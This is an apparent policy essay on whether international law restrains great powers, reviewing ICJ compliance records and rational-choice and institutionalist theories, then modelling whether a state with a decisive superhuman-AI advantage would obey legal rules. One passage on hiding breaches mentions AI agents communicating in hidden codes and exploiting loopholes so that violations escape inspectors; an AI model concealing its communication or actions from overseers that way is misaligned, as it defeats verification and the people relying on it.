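The Philippines brought its case over the South China Sea in January 2013, after China had taken control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground about 200 kilometres from the Philippine coast. China had joined the Law of the Sea Convention but refused to take part in the case. As Fortune (2016) reported, it claimed that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, and its foreign ministry published a detailed rebuttal as soon as the tribunal ruled. China has built a military base on Mischief Reef, which lies in the Philippines' economic zone. Full compliance with the ruling would presumably mean leaving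 the reef, which China has not done.

Webb notes that China has sometimes let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, but it isn't clear that the award had much to do with this. Rodrigo Duterte, who became the Philippine president shortly before the award, called it a piece of paper that would "take the back seat" in his talks with China, so the fishermen may have benefited from better relations instead. In 2023 the Philippines found a 300-metre floating barrier near the shoal, guarded by Chinese coastguard vessels, and sent its own coastguard to cut it.

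In 2022 Russia defied an order from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to immediately suspend its military operations in Ukraine. Ukraine had sued under the Genocide Convention over Russia's claim that Ukraine was committing genocide in the Donbas. The ICJ issued the order on 16 March as a provisional measure, which is binding and protects the parties' rights until the court decides the case. The Kremlin's spokesman rejected the order the next day, saying that the court needed the consent of both sides.

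Russia kept fighting after the International Court of Justice ordered it to suspend operations. In February 2024 the court partly accepted Russia's legal objection, deciding that the Genocide Convention gave it no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claims about the invasion itself. *When does the obligation to comply with provisional measures end*, on Völkerrechtsblog, argues that the order has therefore probably lapsed. The ban on aggression still applies to Russia, but no judgment of the court orders it to stop the war.

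### The raid on Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas, killing dozens of people, and seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. The couple soon pleaded not guilty in a New York court to charges that included conspiracy to import cocaine, according to Good Morning America's *Trump says his 'own morality' is limit to his global power* (2026).

At an emergency meeting of the Security Council two days after the raid, the American ambassador called it a law-enforcement operation and denied that the United States was at war with Venezuela. Trump told the New York Times that Venezuela had been a "real threat" because it had sent drugs and gang members into the United States. Neither argument fits the law well. A state may not make arrests in another country without that country's consent, and drug trafficking is not normally an armed attack that would justify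 self-defence. The United States had refused to recognise Maduro as the lawful president, which helps it argue that he had no immunity in an American court but doesn't give it the right to bomb Caracas.

The United States had done something similar in 1989, when it invaded Panama and brought General Manuel Noriega to trial in Florida. It vetoed a Security Council resolution on the invasion, and the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20.

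Other governments disagreed about the Venezuelan raid. Russia and China condemned it. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Spain issued a joint statement rejecting it, while Argentina's president welcomed it. Several European governments were glad to see Maduro go but avoided saying whether the operation was legal. The UN Secretary-General called the raid a dangerous precedent. The Security Council took no action against the United States, which could have vetoed any resolution.

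Venezuela had no obvious way to sue, because the United States no longer accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction and Venezuela never has. Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over in Caracas and had to deal with Trump, so she had little reason to bring a case when she could not expect to enforce the judgment.

Congress briefly looked more likely to restrain Trump. The Senate voted on 8 January to take up a resolution limiting further military action in Venezuela. The Irish Times' *‘I don’t need international law’*, which reprints the New York Times interview, reports that his talk of staying involved for years may have tipped that vote. A week later the Senate blocked the resolution, with Vice President Vance breaking a tie.

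In the same interview, reporters asked Trump whether anything limited his power in the world. He named his own morality and mind, and added, "I don't need international law." When they pressed him on whether his government had to abide by it, he said it did, but "it depends what your definition of international law is". He didn't think China could use the same reasoning to take Taiwan. He also said he wanted to own Greenland, although a 1951 treaty already lets the United States reopen its old bases there.

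A leader who agrees to follow the law but decides for himself what it means has not promised much. However, these are one president's remarks to reporters, and his ambassador gave the Security Council a legal argument instead of repeating them. On the evidence so far, international law affected how the administration justified the raid, but there is little sign that it affected the decision to carry it out.

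### How often states obey the ICJ

Famous cases like these might give a misleading picture, because compliance gets little publicity. Several researchers have therefore tried to examine the ICJ's judgments as a whole. The usual definition of compliance is that a state accepts the judgment as final and carries out its obligations reasonably and in good faith.

The most thorough early study, by Constanze Schulte, covered all 27 judgments on the merits between 1946 and 2003 that required a state to do something. She called the record generally satisfactory and found open, wilful disregard in only four disputes, including *Nicaragua*. Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, found no outright defiance after *Nicaragua*, but five cases of weaker compliance. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*,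 point out that by his numbers, full compliance also fell from about 80 percent of decisions before 1987 to about 60 percent from then until 2004. With so few judgments, a handful of cases could produce that drop.

Studies that count partial or late performance find higher compliance. *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon 2007) re-examines Paulson's five weaker cases and concludes that almost all the court's decisions since *Nicaragua* had achieved substantial compliance. *Why Comply* (Jones 2012) reaches a similar view of the merits judgments from the same period. In 2014 Joan Donoghue, then a judge on the court, put the compliance rate at perhaps three-quarters.

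More recent judgments have a weaker record of compliance. Webb looked at 20 final judgments from about a decade. Five imposed no obligation, and she doesn't classify two others. States complied fully with five of the remaining 13, partly with four and not at all with four. She may be too quick to count some judgments as failures. A March 2023 judgment required the United States to compensate Iran for actions against Iranian companies, and she counted it as ignored because she had seen no report of negotiations by October.

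Whether a state is counted as complying with a judgment depends heavily on how long the researcher waits. The ICJ ordered Albania to compensate Britain in 1949 for the damage to two warships in the Corfu Channel, and Albania's failure to pay was for decades the standard example of defiance. The two countries settled in 1992 and carried out the settlement in 1996. Waiting can also make law look more effective than it was. In 2011 the court found that Greece had broken an agreement by blocking Macedonia from joining NATO. Webb counts Greece as having complied in 2019, when it ratified Macedonia's membership. But Greece did that only after Macedonia had agreed to change its name, as Greece had wanted all along.

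Compliance rates differ more between types of ruling than between studies. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers 29 rulings by the ICJ and its predecessor. States carried out 25 of them, and another three after an appeal. Webb counts 15 final judgments by tribunals under the Law of the Sea Convention and says states appear to have complied with all but the one against China.

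States comply with provisional measures much less often, probably because these often require a government to stop what it is doing in the middle of a crisis. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts substantive non-compliance at around half of cases since 2001. Yet states have always reported on their compliance when the court asked them to. Governments apparently want to maintain a working relationship with the court even while they disobey it.

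### Allison's claim about the great powers

The day before the South China Sea award, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison predicted that China would ignore it and argued that this was normal for a great power. In *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016), he wrote that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that it believed infringed its sovereignty or national security. He also wrote that none had ever complied with a law of the sea ruling by the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

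Some of Allison's details are wrong. A commentary in Rappler points out that the Permanent Court of Arbitration did not decide the Philippine case and served only as a registry. Allison also counts six American vetoes of resolutions ordering compliance with the *Nicaragua* judgment, but the United States cast only two after the court ruled. He says that Britain disregarded the 2015 award on the Chagos marine reserve, while Webb lists it among those that states seem to have obeyed. Both descriptions are defensible, because the tribunal faulted Britain for failing to consult but did not order it to abolish the reserve.

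The United States, China and Russia have all rejected rulings that affected their security or territorial claims. In 1973 the International Court of Justice asked France to stop nuclear tests that spread fallout over the Pacific. France tested again that summer and the next, then moved its tests underground.

But a refusal isn't always permanent. In 1911 an arbitration commission awarded Mexico a part of El Paso, Texas, that had ended up on the American side when the Rio Grande changed course. The United States rejected the award, but in 1963 President Kennedy agreed to a settlement based largely on it, giving up a strip of territory to a much weaker neighbour. Russia settled the *Arctic Sunrise* case three years after Allison wrote that it had refused to pay. Britain's treaty on the Chagos Islands would be a third example if it takes effect. In all three cases the great power chose when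 to settle and negotiated the terms.

The phrase "in their view" also makes the claim hard to disprove. If a great power obeys a ruling, Allison can reply that it can't have thought its security was at stake. It would be safer to say that great powers do not give up something they consider vital simply because a court tells them to, but sometimes give up part of it later if they can keep the rest.

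*Weapon of the Weak* (Goldenziel, Blochberger and Granholm, 2025) emphasises that weaker states have repeatedly won landmark cases against the most powerful ones. These wins are good evidence that international courts do not simply serve the strong. However, Nicaragua received no compensation after winning its landmark case against the United States.

### Which disputes reach a judge

The high compliance rates have an obvious weakness as evidence, similar to the problem with treaties that require little. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) notes the legal scholar Yuval Shany's objection that states may bring only disputes that are easy to resolve. For example, two neighbours who want a boundary fixed so that oil companies can start drilling will probably accept any reasonable line.

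Powerful states can also keep their hardest cases away from the ICJ. According to figures that Llamzon takes from the American law professor Eric Posner, the share of states accepting the court's general jurisdiction fell from 60 percent in 1950 to 34 percent half a century later. Of the 30 largest economies, 13 accepted it. The number of new treaties giving the court jurisdiction fell from almost ten a year in the two decades after 1945 to about one a year after 1985. France withdrew its general acceptance in 1974, after the nuclear test case, and the United States withdrew its own after *Nicaragua*. Britain has kept its acceptance but narrowed it in 2017, soon after the Marshall Islands tried to sue it over nuclear disarmament.

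The samples show this effect. I count only two recent judgments named by Webb that involved a permanent member of the Security Council: the one on Iranian assets and one in a case that France won. Her compliance rates are therefore very weak evidence of how such a state would respond to a serious defeat.

Shigeru Oda, a long-serving ICJ judge, argued that the court can do little unless both sides truly want a settlement, and he expected states to resist when opponents brought them there against their will. Llamzon tested this and found that how a case reached the court was a poor predictor of compliance. El Salvador and Honduras, for instance, jointly asked the ICJ to settle their border, but didn't finish marking it until 14 years after the 1992 judgment. This counts against the simplest version of Oda's argument, but the selection problem remains because Llamzon could study only cases that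 somebody had managed to bring.

Records of compliance with judgments can also understate the influence of law, because they leave out settlements. The United States paid compensation for the Iranian airliner before the ICJ had ruled on anything, so these records omit that payment. If governments tend to settle when they expect to lose, the cases that reach judgment will more often involve governments unwilling to back down. Allison's evidence has this bias, because he considers only disputes that reached a ruling a great power could reject.

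### Stakes, forum and cost

| Dispute | What compliance required | Whether the state accepted the forum | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | $15.5 million | Yes, for this dispute | Paid in full |
| *Rainbow Warrior* | $7 million, an apology and custody of two agents | Yes, for this dispute | Paid and apologised, but brought the agents home early |
| Iran Air 655 | No ruling | No, it objected | Settled without admitting fault |
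| *Arctic Sunrise* | Release of ship and crew, then €5.4 million | Joined the treaty but denied jurisdiction | Released them and later paid half |
| Chagos Islands | Giving up the islands | No | Refused, then signed a treaty that keeps the base |
| *Nicaragua* | Ending support for the contras and paying reparation | Accepted in general, then walked out | Refused |
| *Avena* | New reviews for 51 prisoners | Yes, through a protocol it later left | President tried to comply, Texas did not |
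| South China Sea | Giving up claims to waters and reefs | Joined the treaty but denied jurisdiction | Refused |
| Ukraine | Suspending the war | Joined the treaty but denied jurisdiction | Refused |

The stakes explain most of the outcomes in this table. Great powers have paid compensation for a sunken ship or a passenger's death even when nobody could force them to, and the amounts were small relative to their budgets. They have not ended a war or abandoned a strategic position because a court ordered it. Britain's treaty over Chagos fits this pattern because the base would stay.

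The choice of forum also seems to matter, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the stakes. Britain and France each agreed to a process designed for one dispute, after negotiating limits on what they could lose. A government is much more likely to do that when it is already willing to pay. The agreements may still have made payment easier by making it look like a settlement rather than giving in.

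*Avena* fits this pattern less well. Complying would have been a small burden, the United States had accepted the forum, and its president wanted to comply. The judgment was not carried out because Texas had no interest in it and Congress did nothing.

None of these states had a decisive advantage, and most of those that paid wanted something from the other side. Even New Zealand, the weakest claimant to be paid in full, held two French officers whom France wanted back. A state with superhuman AI might still compensate the victims of an accident, because that would cost it little. These cases give much less reason to expect it to hand back territory or to stop disarming a rival.

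## The argument that decisive advantage removes legal restraint

A state with a decisive advantage might want nothing from other states that it couldn't simply take. The argument that law would not constrain it runs as follows:

1. States obey costly rules mainly because they fear how other states would respond to a breach. Others might stop obeying the rule themselves (reciprocity), punish the offender (retaliation) or stop trusting it (lost reputation).
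2. A decisive advantage removes these fears.
3. Nothing else restrains a state enough to take their place.
4. The state will want things that international law forbids.
5. Therefore international law will not constrain the state.

The conclusion more or less follows if the four premises are true. But refuting a premise doesn't always show that law would constrain the state. For example, if the state wanted nothing unlawful, it would comply without being constrained by the law.

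### Two accounts of why states obey

The claim about fear comes from rational choice theory, which treats states as selfish actors that weigh gains against losses. Two well-known books apply it to international law and reach quite different conclusions.

Goldsmith and Posner (2005), in *The Limits of International Law*, argue that international law is a product of states pursuing their interests and does not pull states towards compliance against those interests. In an earlier article, *A Theory of Customary International Law*, they examined the old customary rules on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and the capture of ships in wartime, and found that most described what each state wanted to do anyway. They attributed the rest to coercion, or to pairs of states in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat.

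Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, makes the same assumption about selfish states in *How International Law Works* (2008), but is more hopeful. He argues that states comply because of reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Under a 1909 treaty between the United States and Canada, for example, each country could gain by diverting water before it crosses the border, but each expects that the other would then stop complying too, and it would lose more from that than it gained. Unlike reciprocity, retaliation also harms the state that punishes, as trade sanctions do. Reputation matters most in Guzman's account, because a state that breaks its word may struggle to find partners for later agreements.

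The two sides disagree most about rules that bind many states. Goldsmith and Posner doubt that treaties can solve problems that need many states to cooperate, and think that those that seem to succeed work as sets of deals between pairs of states. In *The Promise of International Law*, a review of their book, Guzman (2006) gives the Montreal Protocol as a counterexample, since it greatly reduced the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. He also points out that they accept that states care about their reputations but leave this out of their analysis of such treaties. Without reputation or reciprocity, breaking a treaty now would not harm a state later.

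If Goldsmith and Posner are right, a weak country wronged by a dominant state has only its own power to retaliate, which is close to nothing. Under Guzman's account, the dominant state would also lose some trust among everyone else who hears about the wrong.

Guzman has a stronger argument than Goldsmith and Posner, who deny that customary law has any independent influence on what states do. If a breach damages a state's reputation even slightly, their claim can be true only if no government ever faces a decision close enough for that damage to change it. Norman and Trachtman (2005), in *The Customary International Law Game*, add that Goldsmith and Posner separate law from self-interest by definition. If a rule makes an act less advantageous and a selfish state therefore drops the plan, the law has constrained that state.

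Guzman is less convincing when he asks why the United States worked so hard to get Security Council support for its 2003 invasion of Iraq if law has so little effect. Goldsmith and Posner's general answer is that legal talk takes little effort, and that states engage in it because silence would make them look uncooperative. Guzman replies that much of this talk takes a lot of effort. He is right, but the United States invaded without the Council's support, so the episode shows only that it valued legal approval.

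Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, finds the conclusions of Guzman's book fairly pessimistic. Guzman says that reputation puts "a thumb on the scale", and expects it to matter little when a state has important security interests at stake or doesn't expect to need credible promises later. A government may also care more about looking tough than about looking law-abiding. A state planning to disarm its rivals permanently would have a great deal at stake and little further need for anyone's trust. So even Guzman's optimistic version of rational choice supports most of the sceptic's argument.

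In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, Posner and Goldsmith (2021) assess their own book. They say that it has aged well and that the idealistic view it attacked cannot explain the turmoil in international politics. But Guzman also assumes that states are selfish, so the turmoil is not a serious problem for his view.

### Habit and identity

Guzman notes that Goldsmith and Posner's rational choice theory excludes from the start any preference states might have for obeying international law. The theory therefore can't show that states have no such preference.

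Constructivists, who think that a state's interests depend partly on what kind of state it believes itself to be, argue that officials learn to treat some rules as binding and stop looking for reasons to break them. The Swedish government, for example, doesn't regularly consider whether it would profit from seizing Norway's oil fields, and a sudden lead in AI might not change that. Geisinger, in a review of *How International Law Works*, lists several related explanations, including contact with other countries' legal systems, a wish for esteem, and belief in the rule of law.

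Some treaties seem to need an explanation of this kind. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) objects that none of Guzman's three pressures really applies to the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court. Human rights treaties raise a similar problem, because no government could credibly threaten to mistreat its own people in response to abuses abroad. But the United States, China and Russia have all stayed out of the Rome Statute, so the treaty is weak evidence of how the strongest states behave.

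These motives also depend partly on other countries. A government that wants other countries' esteem might stop caring about their opinion once it sees them as dependents rather than peers. Belief in the rule of law could last longer, but a new leader may not share it, as Trump's remark that he didn't need international law suggests.

Habit would probably restrain a state most in the first months of its lead, while the same officials still followed the same procedures. That might be enough if rivals were about to catch up, but it would be much less reassuring if the lead lasted for decades.

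The claim that only a strong rival can restrain a state enough therefore seems overstated, at least for some states. A state without one might also obey the law because a stable order serves its interests, or because its courts and officials insist on it.

### When a breach pays

Guzman describes his dispute with Goldsmith and Posner over customary law as a question of fact about whether a state gains more from a breach in the short run than it loses in the long run, after discounting those losses. A simple model of repeated dealings makes the question precise.

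Let g be what the state gains from a single breach, over and above what it could get lawfully. Let L be what it loses in each later period because of the way others respond. The discount factor δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 for how much weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one. A loss of L in the next period counts as δL today, the same loss a period later counts as δ²L, and so on. These losses add up to δL/(1−δ), so the state complies as long as

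g ≤ δL/(1−δ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discount factor δ is 0.9 and breaking a rule would gain the state 10. Only the relative size of the gains and losses matters. If other states can take away 2 in every later period, the discounted future losses total 18 and the state complies. If its lead cuts the loss per period to 0.5, the total falls to 4.5 and it breaks the rule. But if AI has also made the state so rich that the breach is worth only 3 to it, it complies again, although other states can still take away only 0.5 per period.

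So the sceptic must show both that other states have become weak and that the dominant state's reasons for breaking the law remain large compared with the harm those states can still do to it.

The model predicts that the state will comply, but this doesn't show that the law constrains it. Others might take away 1.5 of the 2 even if the act were legal, because they would resist any growth in the state's power. Those losses alone would total 13.5 in the future, enough to make the state hold back without the law. If others would take away only 0.5 when the act was legal, the state would go ahead without a rule, so the law would be what stops it.

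The model also assumes that the others keep responding indefinitely. With a loss of 2 per period, they would have to respond for at least eight periods for the losses to outweigh a breach worth 10. The model also assumes that the state is patient. A leader who expects to lose office soon might use a δ of 0.5, which makes an indefinite loss of 2 per period equivalent to losing only 2 today. Such a leader might break the rule even when the state has strong rivals.

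According to Norman and Trachtman, compliance among many states is more likely if they deal with one another often, expect to do so for a long time and can see who has complied. It also helps if the same states deal with one another on other matters. Norman and Trachtman argue that when a rule is part of international law, breaking it puts the rest of the legal system at risk. For example, a state that claimed part of the Moon might find others less willing to honour its patents or extradite its fugitives. Norman and Trachtman's *Measuring the Shadow of the Future* describes a related worry, that a state that breaks the law won't be able to invoke it credibly later. Both consequences would be real for most states but small for one that could force others to respect its patents.

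### Leads that fall short

A state with a decisive advantage has, almost by definition, no need to fear retaliation that could stop it. But the premise that it has nothing to fear from other states isn't quite true, because they could still impose small losses. They could refuse to buy the occupier's copper or to sign its next treaty, even if this didn't make it withdraw.

A government could also be far ahead of its rivals without having a decisive advantage at all, and then the premise is much weaker.

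#### A partial lead

A state with a partial lead would still need some machines, minerals or bases that other countries control. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, during a trade dispute with the United States. The two countries agreed to a truce that autumn. The United States had the world's strongest military, but it couldn't quickly replace Chinese refineries. Superhuman AI might find substitutes sooner, but producing them would still require building plants.

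Dependence on suppliers makes law matter only if they care whether an act is legal. A mining company that wants to sell ore may not, but allies are more likely to. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament narrowly failed to approve a plan to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. One objection was the lack of Security Council approval, although public opposition to the war probably mattered at least as much. The refusal changed the operation but did not prevent it, because the United States invaded from Kuwait instead.

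Forethought notes that a threat to withhold parts for making chips is less likely to work if the leader is a group of countries, because the group could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong opponents outside. Forethought prefers a multilateral project, partly because its members could oppose one another if one turned authoritarian. But outsiders could put less pressure on such a group than on a single country, so they would have to rely even more on its members to restrain each other.

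#### A temporary lead

Suppose other states can impose a loss of only 0.5 a year while the lead lasts, but 2 a year once they catch up. The state in the model complies rather than commit a breach worth 10 if it expects its lead to last up to eight years, and violates the rule if it expects nine or more. The cut-off depends on the invented numbers, but the reasoning seems sound. A government that will soon need other states again has reason to treat them well now, provided they will remember the breach and still want to respond.

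This changes if the state can use a short lead to make its advantage permanent, perhaps by destroying its rivals' AI programmes. Other states would then never catch up to impose the larger losses. A temporary lead might therefore give a state a strong reason to secure lasting dominance quickly, even though it does little to free the state to seize a mine.

#### An uncertain lead

Leaders may not know whether their advantage is decisive. If a breach would gain them 10 but lose them 0.5 a year with a decisive advantage and 2 a year without one, it is worthwhile only if they think the advantage is at least 59 percent likely to be decisive. The threshold would be much higher for an attack on a nuclear power, because leaders who misjudged their advantage could lose their own cities.

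Superhuman AI might forecast wars better than any general, but it would have no record of wars between states with such AI, and rivals would hide their best weapons. Uncertainty can also help the leading state, since a government that overrates its opponent's AI may give in without a fight.

#### A second AI power

If two states had superhuman AI and each could stop the other, both would have ordinary reasons to follow international law in dealing with each other. It is less clear whether that law would protect anyone else.

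Thompson's main addition to Guzman's theory is the "sanctioners' dilemma", in which all the law-abiding states would gain if somebody punished a violator, but each would rather leave the punishing to others. He models it with three players: a possible violator, a powerful state that might punish it, and a third that represents everyone else. The powerful state weighs the harm it suffers from the violation against the harm it would suffer from imposing sanctions. It would also suffer politically if the others saw its sanctions as a selfish power grab and opposed them.

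Suppose the second AI power would lose 5 if the first occupied a small country, and would lose 3 by imposing sanctions in response. It would impose them if other governments supported it, but not if their opposition added another 3 to its losses. Clear law makes their support more likely because they can see that the sanctions respond to a real breach. This is probably the strongest argument for international law in a world with two AI powers, since a rule that no state can enforce alone may still determine whether a coalition forms.

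Sanctions can enforce a rule only if they harm the violator more than obeying it would. No sanctions could do that to a state with a decisive advantage unless it had little to lose by obeying. Such a state could also threaten governments that were considering supporting the sanctions. Even if two states had superhuman AI and neither had a decisive advantage, they might prefer to ignore each other's conquests, and small countries could then lose the protection of the law.

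### Hiding a breach and finding one

Other states can respond only to a breach they know about. In the model, if a breach gains a state 10 but leads to future losses of 18 when others discover it, the state complies only if it thinks discovery is at least about 56 percent likely. Doubt about the facts also protects the state's reputation, because others can't tell whether they should trust it less.

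AI could help a state hide what it was doing. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses limits on AI agents that communicate in hidden codes. Agents could also exploit loopholes, and an act that fits a loophole may not look like a breach even to people who know about it. *Treaty-Following AI* also describes a "security-transparency tradeoff". Inspectors checking how a government uses its AI might see military secrets, so governments have reason to keep them out.

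AI could also make breaches easier to find. Other states could use their own systems to search satellite images, shipping records and network traffic for signs that human analysts would miss. The leading state would have better AI, but hiding a breach is sometimes harder than finding it. A government could not hide its army's occupation of a mining district, though it might hide that it had sabotaged a foreign training run or exceeded an agreed limit on its own training runs.

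A state with a decisive and lasting advantage can act openly, so concealment matters most to a state with a partial or temporary lead, which still has reason to fear how other states would respond if they found out.

### What a very rich state would still want

The argument assumes that the state will want to do things that international law forbids. This is less obvious for a state whose AI has made it enormously rich than for today's governments with better weapons.

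Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy in which 5 percent of output could give every person on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. The world economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. They also imagine a single state that could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life for 0.1 percent of its GDP. Whether such a state gave 0.1 percent or nothing would matter far more than whether it gave 0.1 or 10 percent.

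They make the same point with the example of a planner who cares a little about animals but mostly about people who want cheap meat. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. Once the country is rich enough, even this slight concern for animals leads the planner to discourage it.

A government that cared slightly about legality might behave the same way. It could buy the copper at ten times the market price and hardly notice the expense, so it would gain little by seizing the mine. The gain in the model could fall from 10 to 3 in this way. But Bostrom and colleagues are arguing about which policies would be desirable, not predicting what a rich state would do, and their planner has to care at least a little. A government that cared nothing for the law and feared no response would take the mine for any gain above zero.

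Wealth would do less to ease a government's fears about security. A rival's AI programme could end the state's lead, and the state would have more to lose than before. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a race in which developers neglect safety to get ahead, and of rapid change that could weaken existing agreements. They also suggest that the first to build superintelligent AI could, in some scenarios, determine the whole future. Leaders who believe this will probably think that being first justifies almost any breach of international law.

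Leaders might also break the law for unselfish reasons. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the possibility that somebody will discover a cheap way to destroy humanity, and that preventing this will require intrusive surveillance or suppressing dangerous research. A state with a decisive advantage might sincerely believe that it had to break into foreign laboratories to save everyone. International law would often forbid that too, because the plea of necessity is narrow.

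The model has to change when the prize is a lasting position, because the gain then arrives in every period instead of once. Call it b per period. Taking it is worth b/(1−δ), and the condition for compliance becomes

b ≤ δL.

With δ at 0.9 and L at 2, the state complies only if its gain is at most 1.8 per period. With L at 0.5, the limit is 0.45.

Patience also does little to restrain a state when the gain is lasting. For a one-off gain of 10 with L at 0.5, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the future losses from 4.5 to 49.5, so a very patient state obeys even when others can barely hurt it. But a patient state also places more value on permanent control, so the same increase in δ raises the largest lasting gain it would forgo only from 0.45 to 0.495. Bostrom and colleagues expect that longer lifespans could make more people care about the distant future. That might deter a state from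 seizing a mine, but it would do little to protect a rival's independence.

They also observe that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives. This suggests that the desire for power has limits, as the desire for wealth does. That may be true of most people, but those who compete to lead powerful states are not typical.

The premise is therefore weak for money and resources, which AI could make plentiful. It is much stronger for control over other states' AI and weapons, because economic growth cannot give every government an advantage over the others.

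### Where the argument holds

| Size of lead | Unlawful seizure of resources | Unlawful bid for lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, with continued need for foreign supplies or allies | Argument usually fails | Argument weak unless the state can first end its dependence |
| Temporary | Argument fails if the state will soon need others again | Argument strong if the state can make its lead permanent in time |
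| Uncertain | Argument fails unless leaders are fairly confident | Argument weak, because failure could mean a catastrophic war |
| Contested by a second AI power | Argument fails between the two powers, but may hold against weaker countries | Argument fails unless the two cooperate |
| Decisive, lasting and known to be so | Argument holds for large gains, but is doubtful if wealth makes them small | Argument strong, unless something inside the state restrains it |

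These judgments are about whether law stops the act or makes its consequences too severe. The numbered conclusion, that law will not constrain the state at all, is stronger than the premises support, even for the largest lead.

In the model, a state's decision depends on the extra gain from breaking the rule, and a state can often get nearly everything it wants without an open breach. A state that wants ice from the Moon, for example, would gain very little by also claiming the ground, so even a slight drawback, or an official's slight preference for a legally defensible position, could be enough to deter it. It is much harder to see what a dominant state would gain by leaving a rival's AI programme intact under inspection instead of destroying it. The rival could try again, and a government that feared this would need some other reason to accept the risk.

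## Why a dominant state might keep the law or rewrite it

A dominant state might keep a rule it could safely break because winning other countries' willing compliance is cheaper than forcing them to comply. An occupier has to pay for its troops for as long as the occupation lasts. Countries that willingly accept the dominant state's rules do most of the enforcing themselves, although they usually want that state to accept some limits in return.

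### The bargain after a victory

In *After Victory*, the American political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) examined what the winners of major wars did with their new power. A winner can dominate the other states, withdraw from their disputes, or try to build an order that they will support. Ikenberry argues that winners have had good reasons to build such an order, and that since 1815 they have increasingly done so through institutions such as alliances.

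In Ikenberry's account, weaker states fear that the winner of a major war will either dominate or abandon them. The winner calms these fears by joining institutions that limit how it may use its power and give the weaker states a say. In exchange, the weaker states accept rules that suit the winner and are hard to undo later. The winner gives up some gains now for an order that may outlast its lead. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, which limits what a party can do after winning an election, so that the losers can accept defeat without risking everything.

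The best example is the United States, which led the creation of the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO after the Second World War. Ikenberry thinks other governments trusted it partly because it was a democracy, so they could watch it make decisions and try to influence them. Britain tried something similar in 1815, but the proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly because the autocratic governments could not make binding commitments. He blames the failure of 1919 more on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities.

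Ikenberry also argues that a wider gap in power makes the bargain easier, because the leader can give up more and the others have more to fear. On this argument, superhuman AI would make a state better able to strike the bargain, but not necessarily keener on institutions, because the state must also want something that the others' consent would bring.

The international lawyer Nico Krisch, drawing on the political scientist Lisa Martin, explains in *Imperial International Law* (2004) how a dominant state can benefit from international law. A general rule saves the dominant state from negotiating with each country over each case. Countries that helped write a rule are more willing to follow it, so it needs less enforcement. And rules tend to change slowly, so they protect the dominant state's interests for a while after its power declines. Krisch adds that states obey an authority they consider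 legitimate without calculating the advantage each time. But law makes a dominant state look legitimate only if it sometimes goes against that state's wishes, so the state has to accept some constraint to get this benefit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading state wants to inspect the data centres of fifty countries. A treaty would cost it 20 in concessions and 10 in inspections. Forcing its way in would cost 2 per country, or 100 in all. The treaty saves it 70, even though it could win every confrontation.

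### Whether institutions held the United States back

Two other American political scientists, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, replied that the strongest state needs to give up very little. Their book *World Out of Balance* (2008) examined four supposed limits on American security policy: alliances against the United States, economic interdependence, the need for legitimacy, and international institutions. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, they found that none of these tightly constrained the United States.

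Political scientists have often expected other states to join forces against the strongest one. But as the leader pulls further ahead, a coalition needs more members to match it, and each member has more reason to let the others take the risk. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore argued that past a certain threshold, a greater concentration of power weakens the constraints on the leader. Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, calls this claim bold.

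Wilson Quarterly's *Magnifying American Power* (2009) reports their view that institutions channel American power and make the United States safer, though many had become outdated. A state can value an institution highly for its effect on other states and still ignore that institution when it gets in the way.

Ikenberry and Wohlforth offer different explanations for why no coalition formed against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ikenberry argues that American institutions had reassured potential rivals, while Wohlforth argues that the United States was too strong for a coalition to work. It is hard to separate these explanations using the evidence, because the country was both unusually strong and deeply involved in institutions. But a state with a decisive advantage would, by definition, be too strong for a coalition to work, so it would no longer need to reassure rivals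 to prevent a successful one.

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) bind powerful states. The WTO's record gives some reason for doubt. The United States generally complied with WTO rulings, as Krisch acknowledges, but the winner of a case can get permission to retaliate. In the late 2010s the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

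Brooks and Wohlforth seem closer to the truth than Ikenberry on security. Their argument weakens his less on trade and finance, where the United States had more to gain from other countries' cooperation and the rules were closer to what it would have wanted anyway.

### Changing the rules instead of breaking them

Krisch (2005) thinks dominant states neither simply obey international law nor throw it away. His *International Law in Times of Hegemony* finds a similar pattern under Spanish, British and American dominance. Each state used the law where it helped, stayed outside rules that would have limited it, pushed for rules that gave it a special position, and used its own domestic law to govern people abroad.

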